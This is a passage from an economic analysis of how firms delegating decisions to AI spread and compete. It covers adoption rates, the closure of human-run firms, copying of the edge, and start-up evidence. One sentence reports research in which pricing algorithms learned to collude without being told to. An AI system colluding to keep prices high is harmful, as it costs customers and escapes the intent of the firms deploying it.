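Conversion accounts for most of the decline even at 5% a year, although the example uses a strict ranking rule that real industries do not follow. If closure rates were as weakly related to efficiency as they are in American manufacturing, conversion would account for nearly all of the decline.

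The table assumes that firms never return to human decision-making after handing decisions to AI. If 1% of delegating firms did return each year, as Klarna partly did, and 5% of human-run firms converted, the human-run share would settle at about 13%.

Nobody has measured how fast firms convert to delegating decisions to AI. The closest evidence is on the use of AI tools, but Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of firms' adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on who is surveyed and how the question is worded. Changes within a single survey are a better guide. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025, and businesses expected this to reach 21% within six months. That increase would raise the log odds of using AI by about 0.38 a year, roughly 25 times as fast as closing the worst tenth of factories would raise the log odds of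 a type with a 2% edge. At that pace, the share of firms without AI would fall from 50% to 1% in about 12 years.

AI use doesn't always spread steadily. Aldasoro and colleagues report that in the less financially developed EU countries, the share of firms using AI or big data analytics jumped from 17% to 27% in 2022, then stayed flat in 2023 and 2024. Blandin, Deming and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found large differences in adoption between the US and Europe, which they link partly to how firms manage staff and whether they encourage AI use.

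Delegating decisions to AI may spread much more slowly than using AI tools, since a firm can buy a subscription in an afternoon but has to reorganise itself to delegate. It could also spread suddenly. *The AI Layoff Trap* gives the example of Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that "within the next year, the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion." Cutting staff is not the same as delegating decisions, but it leaves fewer people to approve them.

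### Can rivals copy the edge?

Widespread copying removes most of the gain from delegating decisions to AI, but firms that refuse to delegate still fall behind. Suppose delegating firms always earn $1 million more than human-run ones, but competition passes all the gains on to customers, so the average firm still earns $10 million. When only a few firms delegate, each earns nearly $11 million and the human-run firms earn about $10 million. When 95% delegate, they earn $10.05 million each, and the remaining human-run firms earn $9.05 million. *The AI Layoff Trap* models a similar effect. Each firm expects better AI to win it customers from its rivals, but when they all adopt it, these gains cancel out.

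The $1 million gap can shrink for other reasons. Human-run firms may learn to get more from AI tools without giving up control. An AI supplier with few competitors can also raise its prices. If it charges $900,000 a year more for a system that makes decisions than for one that advises people, firms that delegate keep only $100,000 of the gap.

Delegation could also raise profits without giving any firm an advantage. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without being told to. If they kept prices high across a market, a human-run competitor would benefit too.

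Firms can also copy one another's methods, although they may need help to find them. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which were told how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. Such know-how can give a firm an advantage, but the treatment was only information, which rivals can also obtain.

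The gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. Suppose, for example, that 90 start-ups earn $100,000 each and ten earn $1 million each. If the top ten raised their revenue to $2.71 million and the others stayed the same, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high. A typical firm that copied the leaders might gain nothing, but under a harsh survival rule the wider spread would help firms that use AI.

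Experience with AI gives early adopters a lead, but the lead probably fades. In He and colleagues' preferred model, output rises with the logarithm of the number of lines a developer has written with AI. A developer who has written 100,000 lines produces about 6% more than one who has written 10,000. If both then write another 100,000 lines, the difference falls to about 1.5%. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect productive developers using AI more.

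Some advantages are harder to copy because they depend on what a firm already has. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI raised productivity more in firms that also invested in software and data or in training their workers. An insurer with 30 years of claims records can train or test an AI system on cases that a newcomer can't buy. A firm with ten times as many customers can also spread the cost of adapting and monitoring a system over ten times as much revenue.

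A firm's existing assets can also limit its gains from AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only by about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. An older company may therefore gain less than a start-up from the same AI system.

Start-ups built around AI are also organised differently. *AI-Native Firms* found that they were 25% smaller than other start-ups of the same age and industry, with about 15% lower shares of managers and entry-level staff, but had similar valuations. They were therefore valued at about a third more per employee, although a valuation reflects investors' hopes as well as the firm's earnings. An established company that can't reorganise itself this way could buy one of these start-ups and move its customers over, which would count as a conversion if AI made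 the decisions in the business it bought.
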